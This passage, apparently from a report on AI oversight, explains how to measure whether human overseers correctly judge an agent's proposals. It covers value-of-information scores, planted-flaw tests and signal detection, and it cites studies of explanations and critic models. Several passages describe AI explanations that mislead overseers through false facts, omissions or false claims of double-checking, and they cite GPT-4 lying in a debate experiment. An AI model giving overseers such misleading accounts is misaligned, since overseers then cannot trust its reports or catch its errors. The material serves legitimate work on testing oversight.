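An overseer can match the reference decision because they understood the case, but also because they guessed, deferred to the agent or found its prose convincing. A simple model can separate some of these causes. Suppose each overseer either knows the right decision, accepts whatever the agent recommends, or guesses with equal chances. Let *r* be the match rate when the agent is right and *w* the match rate when it is wrong. Those who know always match, those who defer match only when the agent is right, and those who guess match half the time. It follows that:

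share who know = *r* + *w* − 1

share who defer = *r* − *w*

share who guess = 2(1 − *r*)

For the informative explanation in the archive trial, this gives 55% who know, 35% who defer and 10% who guess. With the bare recommendation, 17% know and 77% defer. With the persuasive explanation, everyone defers. The share who know is therefore 55 points higher with the informative explanation than with the persuasive one, although overall agreement differed by just 1.5 points.

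The model assumes that the cases the agent gets wrong are no harder than the others, and that people without knowledge don't lean towards one action. It can also give impossible results, such as an estimate that −13% of the judges who questioned GPT-4 in the experiment by Michael and colleagues deferred to it. The estimate is negative because GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to see which answer to avoid. A negative share is a warning that overseers are reacting to how the agent argues.

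Reading the records of individual cases can catch what the model misses. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, the researchers examined 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people drew out contradictions or pieced together information from several questions. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer during the chat, so a person who believed it would have matched the correct answer by deferring. In 6, people learned nothing useful and seem to have been lucky. The other 6 included slips in entering the answer, one person who broke the rules by asking someone else, and one who already knew the answer. If the researchers had counted every match as successful scrutiny of the AI, they would have overstated the number of successes by 80%.

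Persuasion is harder to separate from knowledge, because an overseer persuaded by confident wording may sincerely report that the facts convinced them. The evaluator can test for persuasion by adding a fourth group, whose explanation has the same recommendation, length and tone but includes only true facts that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the archive's file format and compression. If this group agrees with the reference decision as often as the group with the real explanation, both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong, the relevant facts made no measurable difference to the overseers' decisions.

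## Weighing agreement by what each mistake costs

The agreement rate counts refusing a safe deletion and approving a harmful one as equal mistakes, although in the archive example the first costs the company 10 and the second costs 100. An evaluator who knows the payoffs can instead score overseers by the value of their decisions, and compare that value with the most that better information could add.

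### What perfect information is worth

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning the true state of each case before deciding, compared with deciding on prior knowledge alone. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, then:

EVPI = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the overseer picks the best action for each state. In the second, they pick a single action for all states. For the archive, the first term is 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8, and the second is 0 because refusing everything is better than approving everything. The EVPI is therefore 8 per query.

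When there are only two actions, the EVPI equals the chance that the default is wrong multiplied by the cost of that mistake. Refusing an archive deletion is wrong 80% of the time, and a wrong refusal costs 10, so perfect information is worth 8. In Tong's warehouse, approving the grasp is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong approval costs 840, so perfect information is worth 252.

The recovered share is the fraction of the EVPI that overseers gain when they decide with the explanation:

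recovered share = (average payoff with the explanation − payoff of the best single action) / EVPI

An overseer who gets every case right has a share of 100%. A share of zero means the company would have done just as well by applying its default to every request.

### Two explanations compared

Suppose the agent's records show which archives are safe, and the evaluator tests two ways of explaining them.

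| Overseers' decisions | Safe deletions approved | Harmful deletions approved | Agreement rate | Average payoff | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation A | 90% | 5% | 91% | 6.2 | 77.5% |
| With explanation B | 100% | 30% | 94% | 2 | 25% |
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | −12 | −150% |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0% |

Overseers make nine mistakes per 100 cases with A and six with B. With A, eight of the mistakes are refusals of safe deletions and one is a harmful approval, for a total cost of 180. All six mistakes with B are harmful approvals, and they cost 600. An evaluator who chose by agreement rate would pick B, which is worth less than a third as much as A. If overseers with B approved two more harmful deletions, their agreement rate would still be 92%, but the company would do no better than if it refused every request unread.

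If *a* is the share of safe deletions that overseers approve and *h* is the share of harmful deletions they approve, the recovered share in this example is *a* − 2.5*h*. An explanation that raises *h* by 10 percentage points must therefore also raise *a* by 25 points to keep the recovered share from falling.

Perfect information can be an unfair standard for an explanation. If the agent had searched only a year of logs, perfect use of that search would give an average payoff of 3, which is 37.5% of the EVPI. The evaluator should also divide the explanation's gain by the largest gain possible with what the agent and overseer know between them. An explanation that gained 2.4 here would recover 30% of the EVPI but 80% of the value of the available knowledge.

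### Approving too often and approving the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a similar scale. They set 0 at the score of the better of two fixed policies, always trusting the AI or always trusting one's own first judgement, and 1 at the score of an ideal reasoner who chooses between the two in each case. They split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

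To apply this to the archive, suppose the agent always recommends deletion and overseers on their own would always refuse. Overseers then follow the agent whenever they approve, which is 73% of the time with explanation A and 86% with B. An ideal reasoner who had to approve exactly 73 archives would choose 73 safe ones, for a total of 730. With A, overseers total 620 out of a possible 800. They lose 70 by approving too few archives and 110 by approving some of the wrong ones.

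With B, the whole loss of 600 comes from approving too many archives. Any set of 86 approvals would include at least six harmful archives, and these overseers approved exactly six. Telling them to demand stronger evidence before approving might therefore help more than rewriting the explanation, although the calculation doesn't prove that they could have recognised those six.

### A framework for valuing explanations

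Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, set out the most complete version of this approach for explanations of AI. The evaluator specifies the possible actions and states, the payoffs, and the prior probability of each state. The framework then scores an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each piece of evidence occurs in each state, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The reasoner's score with no evidence about the individual case is the rational baseline. Its score with all the available evidence is the rational benchmark, which nobody with the same evidence can beat on average.

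Guo and colleagues define three kinds of value on this scale:

- The theoretical value is the benchmark minus the baseline. It depends on the decision problem and not on any particular explanation, so the evaluator can calculate it before recruiting anyone.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the benchmark that people's decisions without the explanation do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the average payoff of people who get the explanation minus that of people who don't, with the evaluator assigning them to the two groups at random.

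Suppose that overseers with a bare recommendation approve 60 of the 80 safe deletions and 4 of the 20 harmful ones, because they remember some of the contracts. Their average payoff is 2. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them and also average 2. The benchmark is 8, so the human-complementary value is 6. Explanation A raises the payoff to 6.2, so its behavioural value is 4.2, or 70% of the human-complementary value. Explanation B raises the agreement rate from 76% to 94%, but the payoff stays at 2, so its behavioural value is zero.

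The human-complementary value measures what people's decisions reveal, which can differ from how good those decisions are. An overseer who approved only the harmful deletions would lose a lot of money, but an ideal reasoner could reverse each decision and score 8. The evaluator would then find no human-complementary value, even though the overseer badly needed help. The evaluator should therefore also report the overseers' actual payoffs.

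Guo and colleagues also calculated the theoretical value for the decision whether to order an invasive biopsy after a chest X-ray. They scored a biopsy that found disease as 1, a needless biopsy as 0, and no biopsy as 0.5. Using the X-rays well added about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the baseline, so there was room for an explanation to help. They examined four types of explanation, two that scored the importance of parts of the image and two that showed similar cases. None of the four carried much information about the disease on its own, so a doctor would still have had to get most of it from the X-ray. The doctors' decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the example illustrates the calculation but does not test real doctors.

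### Why an ideal reasoner may not need the explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the AI's inputs and its prediction. Let *x* be the inputs, *ŷ* the prediction and *z* the explanation. They assume that a fixed procedure produces *z* from *x* and *ŷ*. Anyone who knows *x* and *ŷ* could then work out *z* without being told it. Once *x* and *ŷ* are known, *z* is the same whatever the true state *s* is, so by Bayes' rule:

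*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Since the probabilities don't change, the best action and its expected payoff don't change either. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing evidence cannot make it more useful to an ideal reasoner. For the same reason, the AI's prediction doesn't help an ideal reasoner who already has all the AI's inputs.

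Anyone who offers such an explanation therefore assumes that people fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people extract only part of the information in the inputs, and others form correct beliefs but choose badly. An explanation could help the first group by pointing out evidence they would have missed, and the second by helping them judge whether the AI's prediction is correct. The chief executive in Tong's example belongs in the first group if she has the whole codebase in front of her but cannot read it.

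The proof does not apply to most deference queries, because the overseer doesn't have the AI's inputs and so cannot work out the explanation for themselves. An explanation that reports the result of the year-long search supplies new evidence, and raises an ideal overseer's average payoff from 0 to 3 per query. Guo and colleagues had in mind explanations that help people use evidence they already have.

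Because of this difference, the ideal reasoner used to set the benchmark should also know what the agent knows. If it knew only what the overseer could see, the benchmark would be 0, and real overseers who read the explanation could beat it. The benchmark also assumes that the reasoner knows how often harmful archives pass a year-long search. A real overseer may not know this, so an explanation that includes the figure could be worth far more to them than one that gives only the search result.

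### What happened when researchers applied the framework

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse two well-known experiments. The first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), tested how well online workers could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by other workers. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. The AI, a simple text classifier, was right 87% of the time.

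| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heatmap of the ten words that mattered most to it | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 over the AI's answer alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), but highlighting ten random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Guo and colleagues point out that people were poor at this task without an explanation, so the reviews contained plenty of unused information for an explanation to bring out. But random highlighting is unlikely to have brought it out.

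A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that both heatmaps made people follow the AI more often. People followed it 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, a significant difference. Since the AI was usually right, following it more often raised accuracy regardless of what people understood. With the real heatmap, Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between how often people followed correct answers and how often they followed incorrect ones.

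They found another sign that people responded more to the presence of extra information than to its content. In some conditions, they falsely told participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. These participants still followed the AI more than those who had no information about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the AI was right 5 times out of 10.

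This experiment counted every mistake equally. If half of the test reviews were fake, as in the full collection, giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, people with the heatmap recovered about 45% of the value of perfect information, and would have recovered 74% by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues (2024) found that even an ideal choice between the person's answer and the AI's would have improved only slightly on the AI alone, so the experiment gave people very little opportunity to show that they could catch the AI's mistakes.

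Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two tasks in which people judged whether a review was positive or negative. Compared with showing the AI's confidence without an explanation, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between 0.00 and +0.01 for book reviews and between −0.02 and 0.00 for beer reviews. The explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the failure before the study, which is plausible,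 but they made the prediction after the results were known.

The 2024 paper covers the third task, multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and its findings complicate the usual account of over-reliance. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance only a little, while following it on the wrong questions hurt it much more. Explanations that only made people more sceptical would not have fixed this, because people needed help telling which of the AI's answers were wrong.

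Choosing explanations by what people have missed may work better. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SHAP, a standard method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The adapted version highlights the inputs whose information was missing from people's own decisions. In an experiment with online workers, adding these highlights to an ordinary SHAP explanation reduced errors more than the ordinary explanation alone. For the archive, an evaluator could first find out which hazards overseers tend to miss, then test an explanation that concentrates on those.

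### The evidence across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes, each of which is one measured difference in performance. They come from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The finding about explanations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it mostly comes from comparing different experiments, with different tasks and participants, and their results varied greatly. A useful type of explanation could easily go undetected in the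 average.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same 74 papers and offers one possible reason for the result. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the combination did 0.30 better, although that estimate is also consistent with no benefit. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Most overseers of deference queries get little feedback, so the result without feedback is more relevant to them.

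In the preprint of their review, Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. In some settings, such as radiology and bail decisions, they point out that rare errors can be extremely serious, and they suggest measures that account for how likely and how serious each kind of error is. Until more experiments use such measures, the average result can't show whether explanations prevent the most serious mistakes.

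### When the payoffs are uncertain

A company may know that allowing a harmful deletion is worse than refusing a safe one, but not how much worse. The evaluator can then recalculate the recovered share for a range of losses from a harmful deletion. The table shows the results for explanations A and B, with a safe deletion still worth 10.

| Loss from a harmful deletion | Best default | Share with A | Share with B |
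|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Approve | 55% | 70% |
| 50 | Refuse | 84% | 62.5% |
| 100 | Refuse | 77.5% | 25% |
| 500 | Refuse | 27.5% | −275% |

At a loss of 10, both kinds of mistake count equally, and the agreement rate ranks the explanations correctly. A becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 16, so a company that can't decide whether the loss is 50 or 500 can still choose A. It should not use B unless it is sure the loss is below about 133, because above that, refusing every deletion is better than using B. The table assumes that overseers approve the same deletions at every loss, so an evaluator who would tell them a different figure needs to repeat the test.

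Guo and colleagues give a more general version of this check for problems with two states. Any set of payoffs implies one or more thresholds at which the best action changes, such as 1 in 11 for the archive. The evaluator calculates how valuable each explanation is to an ideal reasoner at every threshold between 0 and 1. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it contains at least as much useful information whatever the payoffs are. If the ranking changes at some threshold, the evaluator has to find out which side of it the company's payoffs fall on.

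### When every explanation is different

The EVPI is easy to calculate because it needs only the payoffs and the base rate. The benchmark also requires an estimate of how likely harm is given each possible piece of evidence, which is difficult when the evidence is text. If every explanation in the test is unique, a pattern-finding program can overfit by memorizing which text went with which outcome. It would then appear to predict harm perfectly and set the benchmark at 8, even if the agent's records could support a score of only 3, and good overseers would look poor by comparison.

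Guo and colleagues address this by sorting similar texts into groups and estimating the chance of harm for each group instead of each text. They make the estimates on one part of the data and accept a grouping only if the ideal reasoner does almost as well on the rest as on that part. For the archive, the evaluator might group explanations by the length of the log search and whether it covered customers' access.

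Grouping also discards information, so an overseer who notices a detail that the groups ignore could score above the resulting benchmark. In their 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues therefore treat the overfitted figure as an upper bound and the grouped figure as a lower bound. If the bounds are 3 and 8, overseers who average 2.4 have recovered between 30% and 80% of what the evidence could support. The evaluator can narrow this range by testing more cases or having informed judges estimate the chance of harm directly.

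The evaluator can also score decisions using estimates like these instead of outcomes. If the judges estimate a 1 in 17 chance that deleting an archive will cause harm, the evaluator can count an approval as about +3.5, whether or not the deletion later caused harm. This avoids penalising an overseer for bad luck, but any bias in the judges' estimates carries over into the recovered share.

### When rare cases dominate

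In a test of 100 archives, one extra refusal of a safe deletion lowers the recovered share by 1.25 percentage points, and one extra approval of a harmful deletion lowers it by 12.5. The result therefore depends heavily on a few cases. With 320 safe and 80 harmful archives, each judged by a different overseer, the share for explanation A would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Testing 200 of each and weighting the results back to 80% and 20% would reduce this to about 9 points, but the higher proportion of harmful archives could again make overseers more suspicious.

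More extreme losses make the problem much worse. Suppose one archive in 1,000 holds the only copy of records that the company must keep by law, and deleting it would cost 10,000. The EVPI is still 8, because informed and uninformed overseers would both refuse that deletion. But the recovered share now depends on how overseers handle a case they will almost never see. If overseers with explanation A approve 5% of these deletions, their share is about 71%, but if they approve half, it is about 15%. A random sample of 400 archives has a two in three chance of containing none of these cases, so the test probably couldn't distinguish between these approval rates.

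The evaluator has to build disaster cases deliberately and test them separately. If overseers refuse all 60 of a set of realistic examples, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true approval rate is below about 5%. Multiplying that rate by the disaster's estimated frequency and severity gives the expected loss. The frequency may be little more than a guess, and if it is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is five times as large. It is therefore better to report the approval rate for disasters alongside the recovered share than to include it only in the average.

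### Negative shares

A negative recovered share means that overseers did worse with the explanation than they would have by always following the default. The evaluator should report the negative value, because rounding it up to zero would make an explanation that causes large losses look the same as one that has no effect.

An explanation with a negative share may still have helped, because overseers might have done even worse without it. Suppose that with a bare recommendation, overseers approve all 80 safe deletions and 18 of the 20 harmful ones, for an average payoff of −10. Explanation B raises this to +2. Its behavioural value is 12, more than the EVPI of 8, yet its recovered share is only 25%. Guo and colleagues regard a result like this as a sign of poor task design, since people would have improved just by learning the prior probabilities. Here, telling overseers to refuse everything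 would have produced 10 of the 12 points of improvement.

The share also becomes unstable when there is little to gain. If only 1% of the archives were harmful, the best default would be to approve everything, and the EVPI would be 1. An overseer who caught every harmful deletion but refused 10% of the safe ones would have a share of 1%. Refusing 11% of the safe ones would lower it to about −9%. An evaluator who combines results from several departments should add up the gains and the EVPIs before dividing, because otherwise one department with an EVPI near zero could determine the average.

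## Measuring whether the overseer catches errors

One harmful approval does the archive's owner as much harm as ten needless refusals, so an evaluator will often want to know how reliably overseers stop a bad proposal. Many rules on human oversight depend on people being able to do this. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that, on most of the evidence, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. An evaluator can test a particular group of overseers by planting flaws in some of the agent's proposals and measuring the error-detection rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that the overseers reject or flag.

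### Planting flaws

The evaluator starts with sound proposals, for which the reference decision is to approve. For each one, they write a second version with a flaw that makes refusal the right decision. They keep the length, tone and layout the same so that overseers can't detect the flaw from style. Each overseer sees only one version from each pair. The table shows four kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | What is wrong with the explanation | Why the overseer should refuse |
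|---|---|---|
| False fact | It reports a clean search of a year's logs, but the agent searched only thirty days | The chance of harm is 1 in 9 |
| Omitted fact | It reports a clean year-long search but not that logging was down for eleven months | The chance of harm is about 1 in 9 |
| Bad inference | It correctly reports a thirty-day search, then concludes that no yearly job needs the files | The chance of harm is 1 in 9 |
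| Misjudged value | It gives the correct 1 in 9 chance of harm, but puts the loss at 20 instead of 100 | At a loss of 100, approval is worth −2.2 on average |

People who didn't write the flaws should then read the full record for each version, without knowing which is which, and decide whether to approve it. The evaluator keeps a pair only if these reviewers approve the sound version and refuse the flawed one. This removes errors that don't affect the decision, such as an agent reporting a 364-day search as a year. It also removes supposedly sound proposals with a real flaw that the evaluator missed, which would otherwise count against an overseer who noticed it.

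Counting misjudged values requires an agreed standard. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes this point about unfair outputs, which nobody can count until someone chooses a definition of fairness. For the archive, the standard is the company's payoffs.

Overseers should know that some proposals may be wrong, but not how many. If they knew that half were flawed, they could keep refusing proposals until they reached half. The evaluator should also ask for the reason behind each refusal. An overseer who refuses to delete the archive with the logging fault because "old files can be important" has stopped a harmful deletion without finding the flaw, and would probably refuse the sound version of the proposal too.

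### Omissions

An explanation can leave out the fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent gives the same explanation for a safe archive and for the archive with the logging fault, that it searched a year of logs and found nothing. An overseer who has only the text cannot tell the two apart. If they refuse 30% of the sound proposals, they will on average also refuse 30% of the flawed ones, however skilled they are, without having detected the flaw in any of them.

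A test of omissions therefore must let overseers do what they could do at work, such as question the agent, open the log or call the legal department. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between whether an overseer can access a sign of trouble and whether they notice it. The evaluator can make the same distinction by recording what each overseer looked at. This record shows whether an overseer who missed the gap needed a reason to open the log or needed help reading it.

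The evaluator can also compare layouts for the explanation. A standard form might require the agent to list any period when logging was down. An agent that omits the fault must then leave a visible blank or write something false, which the overseer can check against the log. In two online experiments on checking information that an AI had extracted from documents, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that both the information people received beforehand and how the task presented the results significantly affected how well they detected errors.

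### Suspicion is not the same as knowledge

An overseer can raise their error-detection rate to 100% by refusing everything. The evaluator therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that the overseer refuses. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into separate measures of how well someone tells flawed proposals from sound ones and how readily they refuse. If *H* is the error-detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then:

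*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into the point on a normal curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is about 0.84. Sensitivity, *d′*, is 0 for someone who refuses flawed and sound proposals equally often. The criterion, *c*, is negative for someone who leans towards refusal.

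Suppose an even-handed overseer and a suspicious one each judge the agent's proposals to delete 100 archives, 20 of them harmful.

| Overseer | Flaws caught | Sound proposals refused | *d′* | *c* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Suspicious | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 | 3.0 |

The suspicious overseer catches more flaws but is no better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. They earn the company more because harmful deletions are so expensive that it is worth refusing readily. The best criterion depends on the payoffs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes, and also on the base rate. Here the best criterion is ln(0.80 × 10 / (0.20 × 100)) / *d′*, or about −0.54 for the even-handed overseer. With that criterion, the even-handed overseer would catch 92% of flaws, refuse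 38% of sound proposals and average about 3.3. An instruction to be warier would therefore help them more than a small improvement in the explanation. Raising *d′* takes better information or more skill in using it.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of *d′*. With 50 flawed and 50 sound proposals, each judged by a different person, the even-handed overseers' 1.68 has a margin of error of about ±0.56. Perfect scores also need a correction, because *z*(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of proposals. The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses *A′*, which doesn't assume normal curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. *A′* is 0.88 for the even-handed overseer and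 0.84 for the suspicious one, so the conclusion is the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors in this way, with five language models as the overseers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The customer review that exposed the error was always on screen. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own work, from no account to a long one in which the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the broken criterion.

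The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account. But when the reviews didn't show which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models had mainly become more likely to report errors. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told errors from correct cases, did not fall (2.42 and 2.68), though it is imprecise with so few misses. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% in one model, but by only 8 and 11 points in two others.

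In about 60% of these false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review eliminated that reason and, with the longest account, cut the worst model's false-alarm rate from 96% to 65%. An agent that quotes logs to an overseer should also say which system each extract comes from. The study doesn't show how people would react, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more accepting. Nor does the study test omissions, since the evidence of the error was always visible.

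*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a change in how much evidence people require. Two designs could then look equally good even though one leads to more harmful approvals and the other to more needless refusals.

### When flaws are rare

Most planted-flaw tests contain far more flaws than real work does, because otherwise they would take too long. This tends to overstate how well overseers catch errors in real work, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this low-prevalence effect by reducing the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

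*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before they reported one, a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity didn't change significantly (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies found larger shifts in the evidence people required, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

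The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Overseers of deference queries seldom find out, so their shift may be smaller. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count borderline items as targets once real targets became rare. Caruso and colleagues combined only studies of visual search, and the effect could differ when people read explanations.

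An overseer has reason to relax when flaws are rare. If 1% of proposals are flawed, the even-handed overseer will catch 8 of the 10 flaws in 1,000 proposals but refuse 198 sound ones. With the archive's payoffs, an overseer with a *d′* of 1.68 would do best to catch only about 30% of such rare flaws, because catching more would mean refusing too many safe deletions. A low error-detection rate at work can therefore mean that the overseer is careless, or that the explanation doesn't let even a careful overseer separate good proposals from bad.

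Measuring the error-detection rate directly under realistic conditions takes a lot of work, since an evaluator would need 5,000 proposals to get 50 flaws if 1% of proposals are flawed. If sensitivity stays the same, as it did on average in the image studies, the evaluator can instead measure *d′* in a test with many flaws, then measure only the false-alarm rate, *F*, in realistic sessions, where sound proposals are plentiful. The predicted error-detection rate is the one whose *z* equals *d′* + *z*(*F*). If the even-handed overseers refuse 3% of sound proposals in realistic sessions, they should catch about 42% of flaws, compared with 80% in the original test. With 500 sound proposals, the false-alarm rate would be uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points, so the prediction could lie anywhere from 31% to 50%, even if *d′* were known exactly.

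Boredom could make the prediction too optimistic. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Such lapses during a long run of sound proposals could lower an overseer's sensitivity as well as change their criterion. The evaluator should check the prediction by placing a few flaws late in realistic sessions.

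A company could also plant known flaws in its overseers' everyday work, as airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with a known target and told them afterwards where it was. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

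In a second experiment, people looked for two letters, T and O. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a company plants only short log searches, its overseers may get no better at noticing a missing contract.

Other evidence on planting targets is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's earlier version, which used short bursts with many targets, raised false alarms as well as detections. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan.

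### Help from a critic

Overseers may catch more flaws if a model points out possible problems. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had contractors insert bugs into code and trained a critic model to find them. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

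Later work has had mixed results. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped some judges, but did not help when they were no better than the judge at recognising errors. Explanations can also make checking less reliable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2024 fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

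An evaluator testing a critic should give it sound proposals as well as flawed ones. A critic that lists five concerns about every proposal will mention many real flaws, but it may only make overseers more suspicious. If their error-detection and false-alarm rates both rise but *d′* doesn't, the critic hasn't helped them tell sound proposals from flawed ones.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

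Researchers who study AI advice often ask about appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure it. People decide alone, see the AI's advice and decide again. The researchers then calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and, separately, how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

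Without help, the archive's overseer refuses every deletion. Standing firm when the agent wrongly proposes a deletion is therefore the same as catching the flaw, and switching when the agent rightly proposes one is the same as avoiding a false alarm.

The measure fails in Tong's warehouse, where the operator approves by default. If the robot proposes a dangerous grasp, the operator and the robot are both wrong from the start. The measure leaves out this case, the one that matters most, because it counts only cases in which one of them was right and the other wrong. For an overseer who approves by default, the evaluator should use the error-detection and false-alarm rates instead.

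Making people check advice may improve reliance more than explanations do. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they accept advice, reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone. They also cite an exploratory 2025 study of graduate admissions in which discussing the case with a language model improved appropriate reliance.

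### Limiting how often a false claim passes

A planted-flaw test estimates how often, on average, a reviewer catches the flaws planted in it. Zhang and colleagues instead prove an upper limit on the chance that a reviewer accepts a false claim, whatever the AI says to defend it. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, then picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each pick has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a conflict.

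Suppose the organiser carries out any given check correctly at least 90% of the time. A false claim then passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.991, and passes *n* checks with a probability of at most 0.991 to the power *n*. Bringing this below 5% takes 332 checks. Random checking is a poor choice here, because checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

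Checking works better when each check has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues describe random checks of a matrix multiplication that each expose a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such checks together accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. A single complete recalculation would accept a wrong answer at most 6.2% of the time and a correct one at least 94% of the time. Each added check is another chance for someone's slip to cause a correct answer to be rejected, so the organiser, like any overseer, has to trade missed errors against false alarms.

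These percentages rest on assumptions about how reliably people carry out the checks, which Zhang and colleagues did not test on people. A planted-flaw test could not on its own replace these assumptions with measurements, because an average success rate across overseers doesn't show that the limit holds for every false claim and every way of presenting it, including accurate answers that make the check harder to do.

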